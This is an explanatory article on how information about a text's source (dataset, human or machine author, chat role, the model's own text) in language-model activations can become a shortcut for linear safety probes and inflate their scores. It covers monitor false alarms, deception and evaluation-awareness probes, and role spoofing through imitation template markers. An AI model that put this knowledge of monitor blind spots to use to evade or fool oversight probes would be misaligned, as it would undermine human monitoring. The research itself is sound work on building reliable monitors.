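# How signals of a text's source in model activations affect safety probes

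## What a safety probe reads, and how the source of a text gets in

A safety probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes while processing a text and uses them to score some property of that text, such as whether a request asks for harm or whether a reply is deceptive. The model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, call probes a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. But the same numbers also hold information about the text's source, such as which dataset it came from, what kind of author wrote it, or which side of a conversation it belongs to. In training, a probe can learn to use that information instead of the property it was built to detect. An excellent test score may then be a poor guide to how well the probe works on text from other sources.

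### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. In Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, each activation has 3,584 numbers and there are 28 layers, so a text of 100 tokens yields 2,800 activations. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, lets each activation draw on everything earlier in the text. The activation at the last token can therefore hold information about the whole text, and many probes read only that one.

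A model's activations can represent more than what a text means. Models learn by predicting the next token, and a forum post continues differently from a legal contract. Information about genre, format and author helps with this prediction, so it is unsurprising to find it in the activations.

Chat models also wrap text in a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark which parts of a prompt are system instructions, user messages, assistant replies, reasoning or tool output. These tokens have activations too, so anyone building a probe has to decide whether to read them. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts and read the last token of the user's message. Wu and Wei's single-token probe reads a slightly later token, which on Qwen2.5 is the newline after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Fomin compared the two positions on datasets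 absent from training and found large differences in both directions. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, accuracy rose from 43% at the end of the user's message to 65% at the end of the template. On LLMail, a collection of prompt-injection e-mails, it fell from 71% to 29%.

### Two linear probes

Most probes in this literature are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation by a weight and add up the results. Researchers commonly find the weights in one of two ways.

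Logistic regression learns them from examples. For an activation x, the probe computes

p = σ(w · x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for examples with the label "harmful" and close to 0 for the rest. Whatever helps to separate the two piles earns weight, whether or not it has anything to do with harm.

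The difference-of-means direction needs no fitting at all. One averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

The score of a new text is θ · x, which measures how far its activation lies along that direction. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, point out that on paired examples the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. It therefore keeps their differences, including any difference in source.

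Some probes score every token and then take the average or the maximum, so the template affects them too. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's training sets, template tokens made up 53% of the text and were identical in both classes. The researchers removed them because they diluted the average.

### Ranking, thresholds and false alarms

Suppose a probe scores ten prompts. The five harmful ones get 10, 9, 8, 6 and 4, and the five harmless ones get 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1. There are 25 ways to pair a harmful prompt with a harmless one, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 22 of them. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, which here is 22/25 = 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

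A working monitor also needs an alarm threshold, the score at which it raises the alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that set off the alarm.

| Alarm at a score of | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 6 or more | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 4 or more | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 40% |

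Suppose the same ten prompts now come inside e-mails, and the e-mail format adds 3 to every score. The order stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.88. But at the old threshold of 6, the monitor now flags three of the five harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 60%. If only the harmful prompts come as e-mails, the AUROC rises to 0.98 (counting one tie as half), although the probe is no better at recognising harm.

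Deployed monitors can tolerate only very small shifts of this kind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds using a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted most. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system, which uses a linear probe as its first stage, flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. A high AUROC does not guarantee such a low flag rate or show what the probe has detected. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of activation monitors for language-model agents, notes that even an AUROC of 0.998 does not necessarily mean that a probe identifies malicious content.

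### When the benchmark answers the question

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. It trained logistic-regression probes on the activations of Llama-3-8B and two versions of it with different safety training, using 300 harmful requests from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful instructions, and 300 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The probes were about 99.7% accurate on all three models at the early, middle and final layers reported.

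The test used five-fold cross-validation, in which the probe is trained on four fifths of the prompts and tested on the remaining fifth, until every fifth has served as the test set. This guards against a probe that merely memorises its training prompts, but not against one that has learned to distinguish AdvBench prompts from others, because every harmful prompt in the test set also comes from AdvBench. Zhang and colleagues write that the labels coincide with the dataset, so the probe may exploit source, topic or phrasing, and the result does not establish that it detects harm.

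A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the property the label names. If the feature carries information about where the text came from, it is also a source signal. Adding more datasets doesn't solve the problem if each contains only one label. Fomin's benchmark has 17 datasets after two similar ones were merged. Six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so for those eleven, the dataset determines the label. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset 89% of the time from raw activations and 96.6% of the time from the output of a sparse autoencoder, which re-codes activations into many features, with only a few active at once.

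Often the probe does not need a subtle cue. Wu and Wei tested a classifier that used only which words appear in a text and how many, and it reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on each of 14 public safety datasets. Their own data includes harder cases. For example, it pairs a request for a printer that turns out passable "twenty pound" notes with a harmless request that is identical except that it says "stage money".

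### Four kinds of source, four uses

A text's source can mean its author, human or machine, as well as the dataset it came from. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined a dataset of human and ChatGPT-3.5 texts and found that a single feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The machine texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. This incidental formatting difference was at the last token, which their probes read.

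The third kind of source information is the chat role. The same sentence can come from a user, the assistant or a tool, and the chat template marks which. The fourth is whether the text comes from a test or from real use. These four kinds often occur together. A benchmark prompt may be machine-written, have a fixed place in the template and look like a test, so a probe that distinguishes it from ordinary traffic could be using any of these features.

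How a probe fails depends on what it is used for. Kramár and colleagues built input monitors, which check what users send, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests closely resemble those of people who defend networks, and a probe that has learned what an attack dataset looks like would do little to tell them apart.

Deception monitors read the model's replies, but in their training data those replies can carry information from another chat role, the system prompt. Bajwa and Poesio reuse a design from the safety organisation Apollo Research in which the system prompt describes the assistant as honest or deceptive, and the reply is the same unfinished true statement in both cases. The probe reads only the reply, because the words "honest" and "deceptive" in the system prompt would reveal the label. However, attention still carries information from the system prompt into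 the reply's activations. A high score on such pairs could therefore reflect an intention to deceive, or only a trace of the instruction. For that reason, Bajwa and Poesio base their conclusions on other datasets.

Evaluation-awareness measurements are meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Source signals are harder to handle here because the source is part of what the probe should detect. A probe may respond to multiple-choice formatting, which is common in tests, even when the model doesn't recognise the test. Reward models learn from preference comparisons to give a reply a single quality score, which developers use to train other models. A reward model usually computes this score with a linear layer on top of an activation, much as a probe does. If the preferred replies in the training data tend to come from one kind of author, the reward model can learn to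 give higher scores to replies from that kind of author.

### What earlier probing research found

The worry that a probe's accuracy proves less than it seems predates safety probes. In the 2010s, linguists and computer scientists used probes to find out whether language models represent grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether high accuracy shows that the model encodes grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech out of 45 and trained probes to predict these labels as well. A probe can solve such a control task only by memorising words. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a gap of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points.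 Hewitt and Liang call this gap selectivity. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task is therefore poor evidence of better access to grammar.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, recommends the same control. The control is useful against memorisation, which is a real danger with small samples. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a probe trained on 48 prompts, with 4,096 numbers per activation. With so few prompts and so many numbers, a linear classifier can separate any two groups of prompts on different subjects. As a check, the study trains the same kind of probe on harmless contrasts, such as food against technology.

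However, random labels do not expose a source shortcut. If researchers shuffle the labels in the AdvBench and Alpaca experiment, accuracy on new prompts should fall to about 50%, because the labels no longer follow the dataset. Selectivity would then look impressive, at close to 50 points, even if the original probe had learned only to recognise AdvBench. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) discusses a further complication with difference-of-means probes. Researchers often build the direction on one set of texts and apply it to another without training, so the probe's capacity to memorise is no longer the main concern, and they can randomise the direction as well as the labels.

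Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, drew two broader lessons from this literature. The first is that a probe's accuracy shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. In one experiment he reviews, Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical properties from a model's activations and found that removing a property with high probe accuracy could do little damage to the model's predictions. But probes do sometimes find information the model uses. In an earlier experiment, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust activations, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. The second lesson is that a dataset is an imperfect stand-in for a task. In the AdvBench case, the label "harmful" could just as well be "AdvBench", since both would mark the same texts.

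### Three questions to keep apart

To find out whether a text's source can be decoded from activations, researchers train a classifier to predict the source and test it on new texts. Fomin's 96.6% result shows that the source can be decoded for the datasets in that benchmark. It does not show that a harm probe on the same activations is at fault, because a linear probe responds only to differences along its own direction. Source information orthogonal to that direction does not change the probe's score.

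To find out whether a safety probe relies on a text's source, one has to change the source while keeping the harm fixed and see whether the score changes, or test the probe on a dataset not used in training. Fomin found that the directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those relevant to safety, so removing the source information would probably also remove some of the harm signal.

A probe score cannot show whether the model's behaviour depends on the source signal. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the base model refused 224 of 520 AdvBench requests, and the two models with safety training refused 315 and 352. Probe accuracy was about 99.7% for all three. The two sets of prompts were equally easy to tell apart in each model's activations, so this cannot explain why one model refused more than another. To learn whether a model acts on a source signal, one has to change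 the signal, in the text or in the activations, and compare the replies. An input monitor can fail even if the model ignores the signal, since the probe may still rely on it. Whether the model acts on the signal matters much more for evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a test but behaves the same way regardless does not distort the test's result.

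## Can the model tell human writing from machine writing?

Harmful requests and deceptive replies are hard to collect in large numbers, so builders of safety probes often have a language model write them, while the harmless examples come from forums, encyclopedias or chat logs. The labels then partly match whether a person or a model wrote the text. A probe can use this overlap only if activations separate human from machine writing, which they do very well. A linear probe trained to tell the two apart comes close to its best score with fewer than 100 labelled texts.

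### Linear probes on unseen kinds of text

In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran texts through Llama-3-8B and took the last token's activation at every layer. They reduced each activation from 4,096 numbers to 100, one for each of the directions along which the training activations varied most. They then trained one logistic-regression probe per layer and averaged the probes' scores. Their data came from four benchmarks with four parts each. Every part supplied 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts, half of them written by humans.

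| Benchmark | What differs between its parts | AUROC, same part | AUROC, unseen part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | Subject area (ArXiv, Reddit, Yelp, news) | 1.00 | 0.94–0.99 |
| RAID | Generator (Cohere, GPT-4, Llama, Mistral) | 0.97–0.99 | 0.93–0.99 |
| MultiSocial | Language (English, German, Russian, Chinese) | 0.92–0.96 | 0.87–0.93 |
| TSM | Wikipedia writing task | 0.90–0.98 | 0.81–0.95 |

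For the last column, the researchers trained on one part at a time, tested on another and averaged the results for each test part. The probes matched or beat all 16 rival detectors when training and test texts came from the same part, and beat the four strongest of them on unseen parts. Small neural networks did worse than the linear probe, and their performance fell as they became more complex. The boundary between the two kinds of text therefore seems close to linear, so most safety probes can learn it. The probes came close to their best performance with between 10 and 100 training texts, so a safety dataset of a few hundred texts is large enough for a probe to learn to detect authorship by accident.

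Quaremba and colleagues reasonably argue that a genuine signal of machine writing, unlike a quirk of one dataset, should carry over to new domains, but they tested transfer only between the four parts of the same benchmark. If a benchmark's creators processed human and machine texts differently, the resulting quirk could appear in every part and carry over too. The probes' directions were closely aligned within a benchmark but only moderately across benchmarks, and the researchers say they have not established a universal direction.

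*SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) tested a detector across benchmarks. The detector averages the activations of all tokens in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model, and measures at each layer how closely the average points along a human-to-machine direction. The researchers trained it on 500 pairs from MIRAGE, in which GPT-3.5 had polished human texts, and applied it unchanged to DetectRL and to PADBen, a benchmark of paraphrased machine text. It outperformed every other method tested on both. When they trained on DetectRL instead, a fine-tuned text classifier, RoBERTa-Large, did slightly better. So at least in English, some of the signal is common to several benchmarks. They also translated the directions into vocabulary for four models, and in all four the machine side included "endeavors", "utilization" and "utilizing".

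Directions found with logistic regression transferred best between DetectRL's subject areas, while difference-of-means directions fell close to chance in the worst cases. A difference of means also picks up topic, which varies between datasets.

### How much text it takes

*RepreGuard* (2025) compared the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 pairs of human and machine texts. The machine texts came from ChatGPT, Claude-instant, PaLM and Llama-2-70B. The average activations were similar for the two kinds of text over roughly the first 20 tokens. After that, overall activation was higher on machine text, mostly in layers 11 to 32.

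A trained probe can find a difference earlier than that. Quaremba and colleagues cut ArXiv texts to a fixed number of characters and trained a new probe for each length. The AUROC was 0.85 at 25 characters, 0.97 at 125 characters (about 30 tokens), and 0.99 at 200. They also found that human and machine texts were visibly separated by layer 6. These results are compatible with *RepreGuard*, because two groups can have similar average activation levels and still differ along one direction. Short prompts therefore don't prevent a safety probe from picking up signals of a text's source, although those signals are weaker.

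*RepreGuard* also introduces a detector, which takes the main axis of the differences between paired texts as its direction. With only 16 training samples, it averaged an AUROC of 0.90, but it scored 0.95 with activations from Llama-3.1-8B and 0.50, which is chance, with those from GPT-Neo-2.7B. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva also used GPT-Neo-2.7B and obtained at least 0.998 on DetectRL, the benchmark *RepreGuard* used, when training and test texts came from the same source. GPT-Neo's activations therefore contained the information even though *RepreGuard*'s method did not detect it, so one failed probe is not enough to show that a dataset is free of an authorship signal.

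### Authorship or the way someone collected the texts

A score for telling human writing from machine writing can reflect the words and sentence patterns that models tend to use. It can also reflect traces of the collection process, such as stray spaces, cut-off endings or a difference in length. Cleaning the data can remove only these traces.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature that distinguished ChatGPT-3.5 texts from human ones by a final full stop or space. People do not usually end their writing with a space, so this difference probably comes mostly from how the human texts were extracted or stored. The feature's automatically generated description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", did not mention punctuation. An ordinary logistic-regression probe trained on the same dataset also responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran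 it over 2.8 million tokens of general text.

Probes that read only the last token are especially vulnerable to such endings. Quaremba and colleagues found that averaging over all tokens, rather than using only the last, lowered the AUROC by 0.155 on Wikipedia paragraphs that a model had extended. They attribute this to the last token's access to the whole text through attention. That may well be right, but differences in how the texts end could produce the same gap. Retraining the probes on texts stripped of trailing spaces and final punctuation, with both classes cut to the same length, would help distinguish the two explanations.

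Human and machine writing also differ in surface style. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva trained a classifier using only counts of stylistic patterns, and it reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on DetectRL and 0.76 to 0.82 on MIRAGE. Their activation-based detector scored 0.998 or more on DetectRL and about 0.98 on the MIRAGE texts that a model had written from scratch. Activations clearly improve detection, but counting patterns is enough to achieve most of the separation on DetectRL.

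### Three matched corpora

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) controlled the texts much more tightly, using three German corpora that match human texts with machine texts on the same subject. Laubrock also asked whether a model's own answers use the information that a probe can find.

- The chat corpus has 300 messages, 61 by students and 239 by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The students wrote theirs for the study and never published them. Laubrock cut every message to 25 words, because the human and machine messages differed in length.
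- The newspaper corpus has 103 segments from 14 articles, 38 by a local journalist and 65 by GPT-5.4. As far as Laubrock knows, the originals were not available in digital form.
- The textbook corpus has 119 pairs of chapter summaries, one from the book and one by ChatGPT.

Laubrock ran these texts through six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Apertus 1.5 and two sizes of Gemma 3. A base model is trained only to continue text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Laubrock also tested the post-trained version of each model. The probes used activations from the last position of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the layers. Laubrock kept all texts from the same human original together in either the training set or the test set, so a probe could not score higher by recognising a topic.

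To obtain the models' own judgements, Laubrock asked whether a human ("Mensch") or an AI ("KI") had written the text and computed

score = log P("KI") − log P("Mensch"),

averaged over both orders of the two options. The study reports how well these scores rank the texts as d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory, the psychology of telling signal from noise:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC),

where z converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. If the scores of both classes follow normal curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, an AUROC of 0.76 gives 1, and an AUROC of 0.24 gives −1. A negative value means that human texts tend to get the higher "AI" scores. A general leaning towards "human" cannot cause this, since it shifts all scores alike and leaves their order unchanged.

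Converted back to AUROC, the results are as follows. For the answers, each range covers the six models, all with the same plain prompt.

| Corpus | Probes (median) | Word counts | Answers of base models | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.28–0.58 |
| Newspaper | 0.97 | at least 0.99 | 0.40–0.66 | 0.24–0.52 |
| Textbooks | above 0.99 | at least 0.99 | 0.47–0.88 | 0.36–0.68 |

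The classifier in the third column uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words (word n-grams), yet it equals or beats the probes. A probe on the average of the tokens' input embeddings (their vectors before the first layer) reached 0.85 on the chats. So human and machine writing differ largely in vocabulary and style, and the model's layers aren't needed to detect the difference.

The models' answers reflected little of this difference. Many were near chance, and several were below it. After post-training, Qwen3 had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, meaning it gave the human text the higher "AI" score in about three out of four pairs. The final one-word answers did not show this, because in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts.

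On the chats, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of a machine author. The machine messages actually relied more on verbs and had a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages, though those signs may be reliable in formal prose. Larger models may do better. In a pilot with four commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini's confidence ratings tended to score the students' chats as more likely to be machine-written than the machine ones, with an AUROC of 0.20 to 0.34, while Claude Opus 4.6's ratings reached 0.69 to 0.90. But Opus labelled at most 14% of the messages it had written "AI". So asking a model whether it can tell two sources apart is a poor substitute for training a probe.

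### What post-training changes

On identical prompts, the post-trained model was worse than its base model at ranking the texts in 14 of 18 comparisons. Averaged over the six model families, d′ fell by 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). When two more wordings of the prompt were included, the average fall was 0.29. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall under all three wordings, so the tendency across models does not predict what will happen to any one of them. Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers.

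The activations on the text itself changed much less. Laubrock trained probes on one version of a model and applied them to the other. Probes that read the tokens of the text lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average at any depth, while those that read the last position of the prompt lost between 0.7 and 1.9 on average in the upper third of the layers. The 0.15 figure may understate the loss, because most probes on the newspaper and textbook corpora had the highest measurable score, so a small loss would not show. On the chats, where a small loss would show, the largest was 0.16. Copying activations between the two versions of OLMo 2 and of Apertus gave a similar result. From layer 14 of 32 onwards, the change in the answers came from the activations after the text and not from those on the text, though in Apertus the text's activations did contribute at lower layers.

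An authorship signal in a user's text will probably survive a model update, but a safety probe that reads the end of the prompt may need retraining after one.

Post-training can also improve answers. On negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes could tell true from false perfectly in every base model. Apertus's base model still tended to rank false statements above true ones in its answers (d′ = −0.88), while its post-trained version ranked them almost perfectly. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of true-or-false tasks but no request to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. This is consistent with fine-tuning improving the judgements it includes examples of, but the evidence is only correlational.

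### No single direction for machine writing

Laubrock also applied probes trained on the newspaper segments, unchanged, to the chats. The probes ranked the chats backwards, with a median d′ of −0.46 in the Gemma models and −0.48 and −0.60 in Qwen3. The direction that separated human from machine news was slightly opposed to the one for chats, with a cosine of about −0.2. Probes trained on the chats ranked the newspaper segments the right way round, but separated them only weakly.

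A second experiment makes it unlikely that this result was a fluke of the small newspaper corpus, which has 14 articles. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled judgements of other German news texts. The model's answers became nearly perfect on new texts of that kind (d′ of 4.28) and good on the newspaper segments (2.18) and the textbooks (1.39), but they were backwards on the chats (−0.58). Classifiers that counted words or characters in the same news texts also ranked the chats backwards, so the reversal comes from the texts rather than from a peculiarity of the activations.

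This is hard to reconcile with the broad transfer that Quaremba and colleagues and Vishnyakov and Gaintseva report. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Laubrock told the generators to write spontaneous, everyday messages for a group chat, and often showed them a student's other messages to imitate. A direction that responds to words like "utilizing" will not help identify such texts. The results of off-the-shelf detectors vary just as much. EditLens, trained on English texts to estimate how much an AI has edited them, scored 0.99 on Laubrock's textbooks, 0.73 on the newspaper segments and 0.57 on the chats. In the comparison by Quaremba and colleagues, another version of EditLens scored 0.31 on DetectRL's news texts, well below chance.

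If a safety probe has learned to rely on authorship and its harmful training examples were machine-written, it may therefore raise false alarms on machine text in one genre and on human text in another. A builder can't fix this by finding an authorship direction in one corpus and subtracting it everywhere.

### When the model last saw the material

Human and synthetic texts can also differ in whether the model was trained on them, since public human text is often in the training data and freshly generated text is not. *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) showed that activations can carry a related signal about how recently the model was trained on something.

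Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in a row. Each contained questions and answers about different famous people, whose names were replaced with random aliases so that the model couldn't use what it had already learned about them. The researchers then asked the model new questions about the aliases and recorded its activations. The average activations for the six datasets lined up in the order of training. A linear probe distinguished aliases in the first dataset from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, including aliases it hadn't been trained on. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy was about 80%.

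When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier datasets, that dataset moved to the "most recent" end of the line. Thirty more passes over all six datasets mixed together weakened the signal but did not erase it, and the probe's accuracy settled at about 63%. Accuracy was 50%, as expected, when they mixed the datasets from the start, used a model without the fine-tuning, or shuffled the probe's labels. The direction from never-seen to seen material also put the six datasets in the order in which the model was trained on them.

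These experiments concern invented names in small models, and they do not show that any safety probe relies on recency. Probes can also detect authorship without it, since Laubrock's probes separated chats that no model could have seen in training. But when familiar human text is compared with new synthetic text, the two differ in both authorship and recency, and a probe's score cannot show which difference it reflects. Using human texts that are unpublished, or that were written after the model's training data ends, avoids this problem.

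### What to measure before mixing

The first measurement should be the AUROC of a probe that predicts only the source, among texts with the same safety label. If all the human texts are harmless, the generator has to write some harmless ones for this test. The probe should read the same layer and token position as the planned safety probe, and its test texts should come from topics it has not trained on. Results from Quaremba and colleagues suggest that about 100 training texts are enough. Repeating the test after cleaning the endings and equalising the lengths shows how much of the score came from the way the texts were collected. Running it separately for each genre shows whether the direction flips.

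This number, together with the make-up of the dataset, gives the score that a safety probe could reach through authorship alone. Call the source probe's AUROC s, the synthetic share of the positive examples a, and the synthetic share of the negative examples b. If the scores depend only on the source, then

AUROC for the safety label = ½ + (a − b)(s − ½).

A probe that has learned to detect source but not harm can only guess which of two texts is harmful when both come from the same source. When the sources differ, it usually picks the synthetic text, which helps its score only if that text is the harmful one. Suppose 90% of the harmful examples and 10% of the harmless ones are synthetic, and s is 0.97. The probe scores 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.47, or about 0.88. With shares of 60% and 40% it scores 0.59, and with equal shares it scores 0.5, however easy the two sources are to tell apart.

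## What the model records about chat roles and its own text

A machine-written text may be a user's message or an assistant's reply, and a reply may come from the model reading it or from a different one. Activations reflect both differences. The role signal can depend more on how a text is written than on the tags around it, and a model encodes at least some information along different directions when it reads its own text than when it reads other text.

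### How to build a role probe

A probe trained on ordinary conversations could predict a message's role from its writing style, without learning anything about the chat template, because users ask questions and reasoning sections contain phrases like "The user wants". In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) removed this cue by wrapping the same web text in the tags of each role: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They used 250 passages of 1,024 tokens each, which gave 1,250 sequences for each model.

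The researchers then trained a logistic regression at each layer to give every token five probabilities, one per role, which add up to 1. They left out the tags' own activations, so the probe had to learn how a tag changes the activations of the words after it. The probe could also have used position to identify roles, because many reasoning models put the final answer after a reasoning section. To even out the positions, the researchers added random filler in front of the other roles. They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on new web text and also recognised roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

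### Style can outweigh the template

Ye and colleagues applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, held with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They tested the conversation with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table shows the average probability the probes assigned to each text's original role.

| Text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
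|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |

When reasoning text appeared inside user tags, the probe gave the user role a probability of only 2%. It had learned only the effect of tags, yet it responded to reasoning style almost regardless of them.

One conversation about tomatoes is weak evidence, but a larger check on four models gave a similar result. It used 200 conversations, with user messages written by people and new replies generated by each model. Moving the user messages from user tags to tool tags lowered their average user probability by 3 to 12 percentage points, to between 76% and 88%, and their tool probability stayed below 20%. Assistant-style text inside tool tags still scored 85% to 98% as assistant text.

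So style can outweigh the template, although the tags did shift the scores. Because the five probabilities must add up to 1, a strong style signal can hide a weaker tag signal that a different probe might still detect.

The balance between style and template markers as cues also varies between models. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) use role probes to detect text that impersonates another role. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, they asked models whether the message containing a given snippet was a tool result. In one version they pasted several real messages into a single one, so that style pointed to the wrong role. In another they filled messages with random web text and surrounded it with plain-text imitations of the template's markers. Misleading style hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading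 style than with imitation markers. Edelman and colleagues add that a model may rely on different cues in different contexts.

This is partly reassuring for a safety probe trained on one template and used on another. If the probe's scores depend on the words of a message rather than the template's tokens, changing the tags will probably shift the scores less than changing the writing style. But even a small shift matters for a monitor with a strict threshold, and Ye and colleagues varied the tags only within each model's own template. Anyone moving a probe to a new template can score the same harmless messages in both templates and compare the false-positive rates at the old threshold.

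Putting a text in the assistant's turn therefore does not make it look like an assistant's reply in the model's activations. Suppose a probe's builder uses forum posts as harmless "replies" and compares them with harmful replies from a chat model. The probe can still detect the difference in role, whether both sets have identical tags or no tags.

### Lower entropy on own text

A text can have the style of an assistant's reply and still come from a different assistant. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied whether chat models process their own text differently. They measured the entropy of a model's next-token prediction,

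H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and 2.30 when ten are.

For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text without a template. These texts differ in genre and formatting as well as authorship, so the researchers also had Llama and four other chat models answer the same 20 questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?". They then measured Llama's entropy on each answer in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and without a template. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and placing them in the assistant's turn lowered it further. The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on the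 chat version's answers as on the other models' answers.

When all five models read all the answers in the assistant's turn, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This is evidence against the explanation that Llama's answers are simply easier to predict, because easier answers should lower the entropy of any model that reads them. Overall, G. and Lindsey report that a model's entropy on its own text is a third to a quarter of its entropy on other text.

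The effect grows with model size. It was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion, though each size class had only two or three models.

To find out when the effect appears in training, the researchers tested four checkpoints of OLMo-3 32B, an open model with published intermediate versions:

- The base model showed no difference between its own text and other models' text.
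- After supervised fine-tuning, entropy was lower on own text, but only in the assistant's turn. In the other two formats it was higher.
- After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, entropy was lower on own text in all three formats.
- After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the gap widened further.

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO used replies that the model had not generated during that training, so a model can develop the effect without being trained on its own text.

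Whether a text counts as the model's own also depends on the prompt. The researchers had Llama respond to "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting", then placed the first few words of its response at the start of the reply to a vaguer request, "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". For all eight topics tested, entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the same words followed the original request. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the inserted words narrowed an open choice.

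### Swapping in another model's turns

Because a safety probe reads activations and entropy is a property of the model's output, G. and Lindsey also looked at how activations encode entropy and surprise. A token's surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token just before reading it. They sorted activations by the surprise of the incoming token, divided them into bins and averaged each bin. The averages formed a curve ordered from low to high surprise, and its path through the activations shows which directions encode surprise. They did the same for entropy.

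The first comparison was between the base model reading web text and the chat model reading its own replies. At equal levels of surprise or entropy, the two sets of averages had a cosine near zero. But the two cases differed in model, genre and format as well as authorship.

A control experiment used the same chat model and template throughout and varied only the assistant's turns in multi-turn conversations, which were either the model's own or replacements from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The directions were still nearly as orthogonal as before. A comparison with the base model at layer 21 was consistent with this result. On web text, the chat model encoded seven of eight such quantities in directions similar to the base model's, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.74. On the chat model's own replies, the cosines were all negative, from −0.06 to −0.38.

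A linear probe responds only to changes along its own direction, so one that measures surprise perfectly on Qwen's turns would barely respond to surprise on the model's own turns, even though the information would be present in both cases. Testing the probe only on Qwen's turns would miss this failure.

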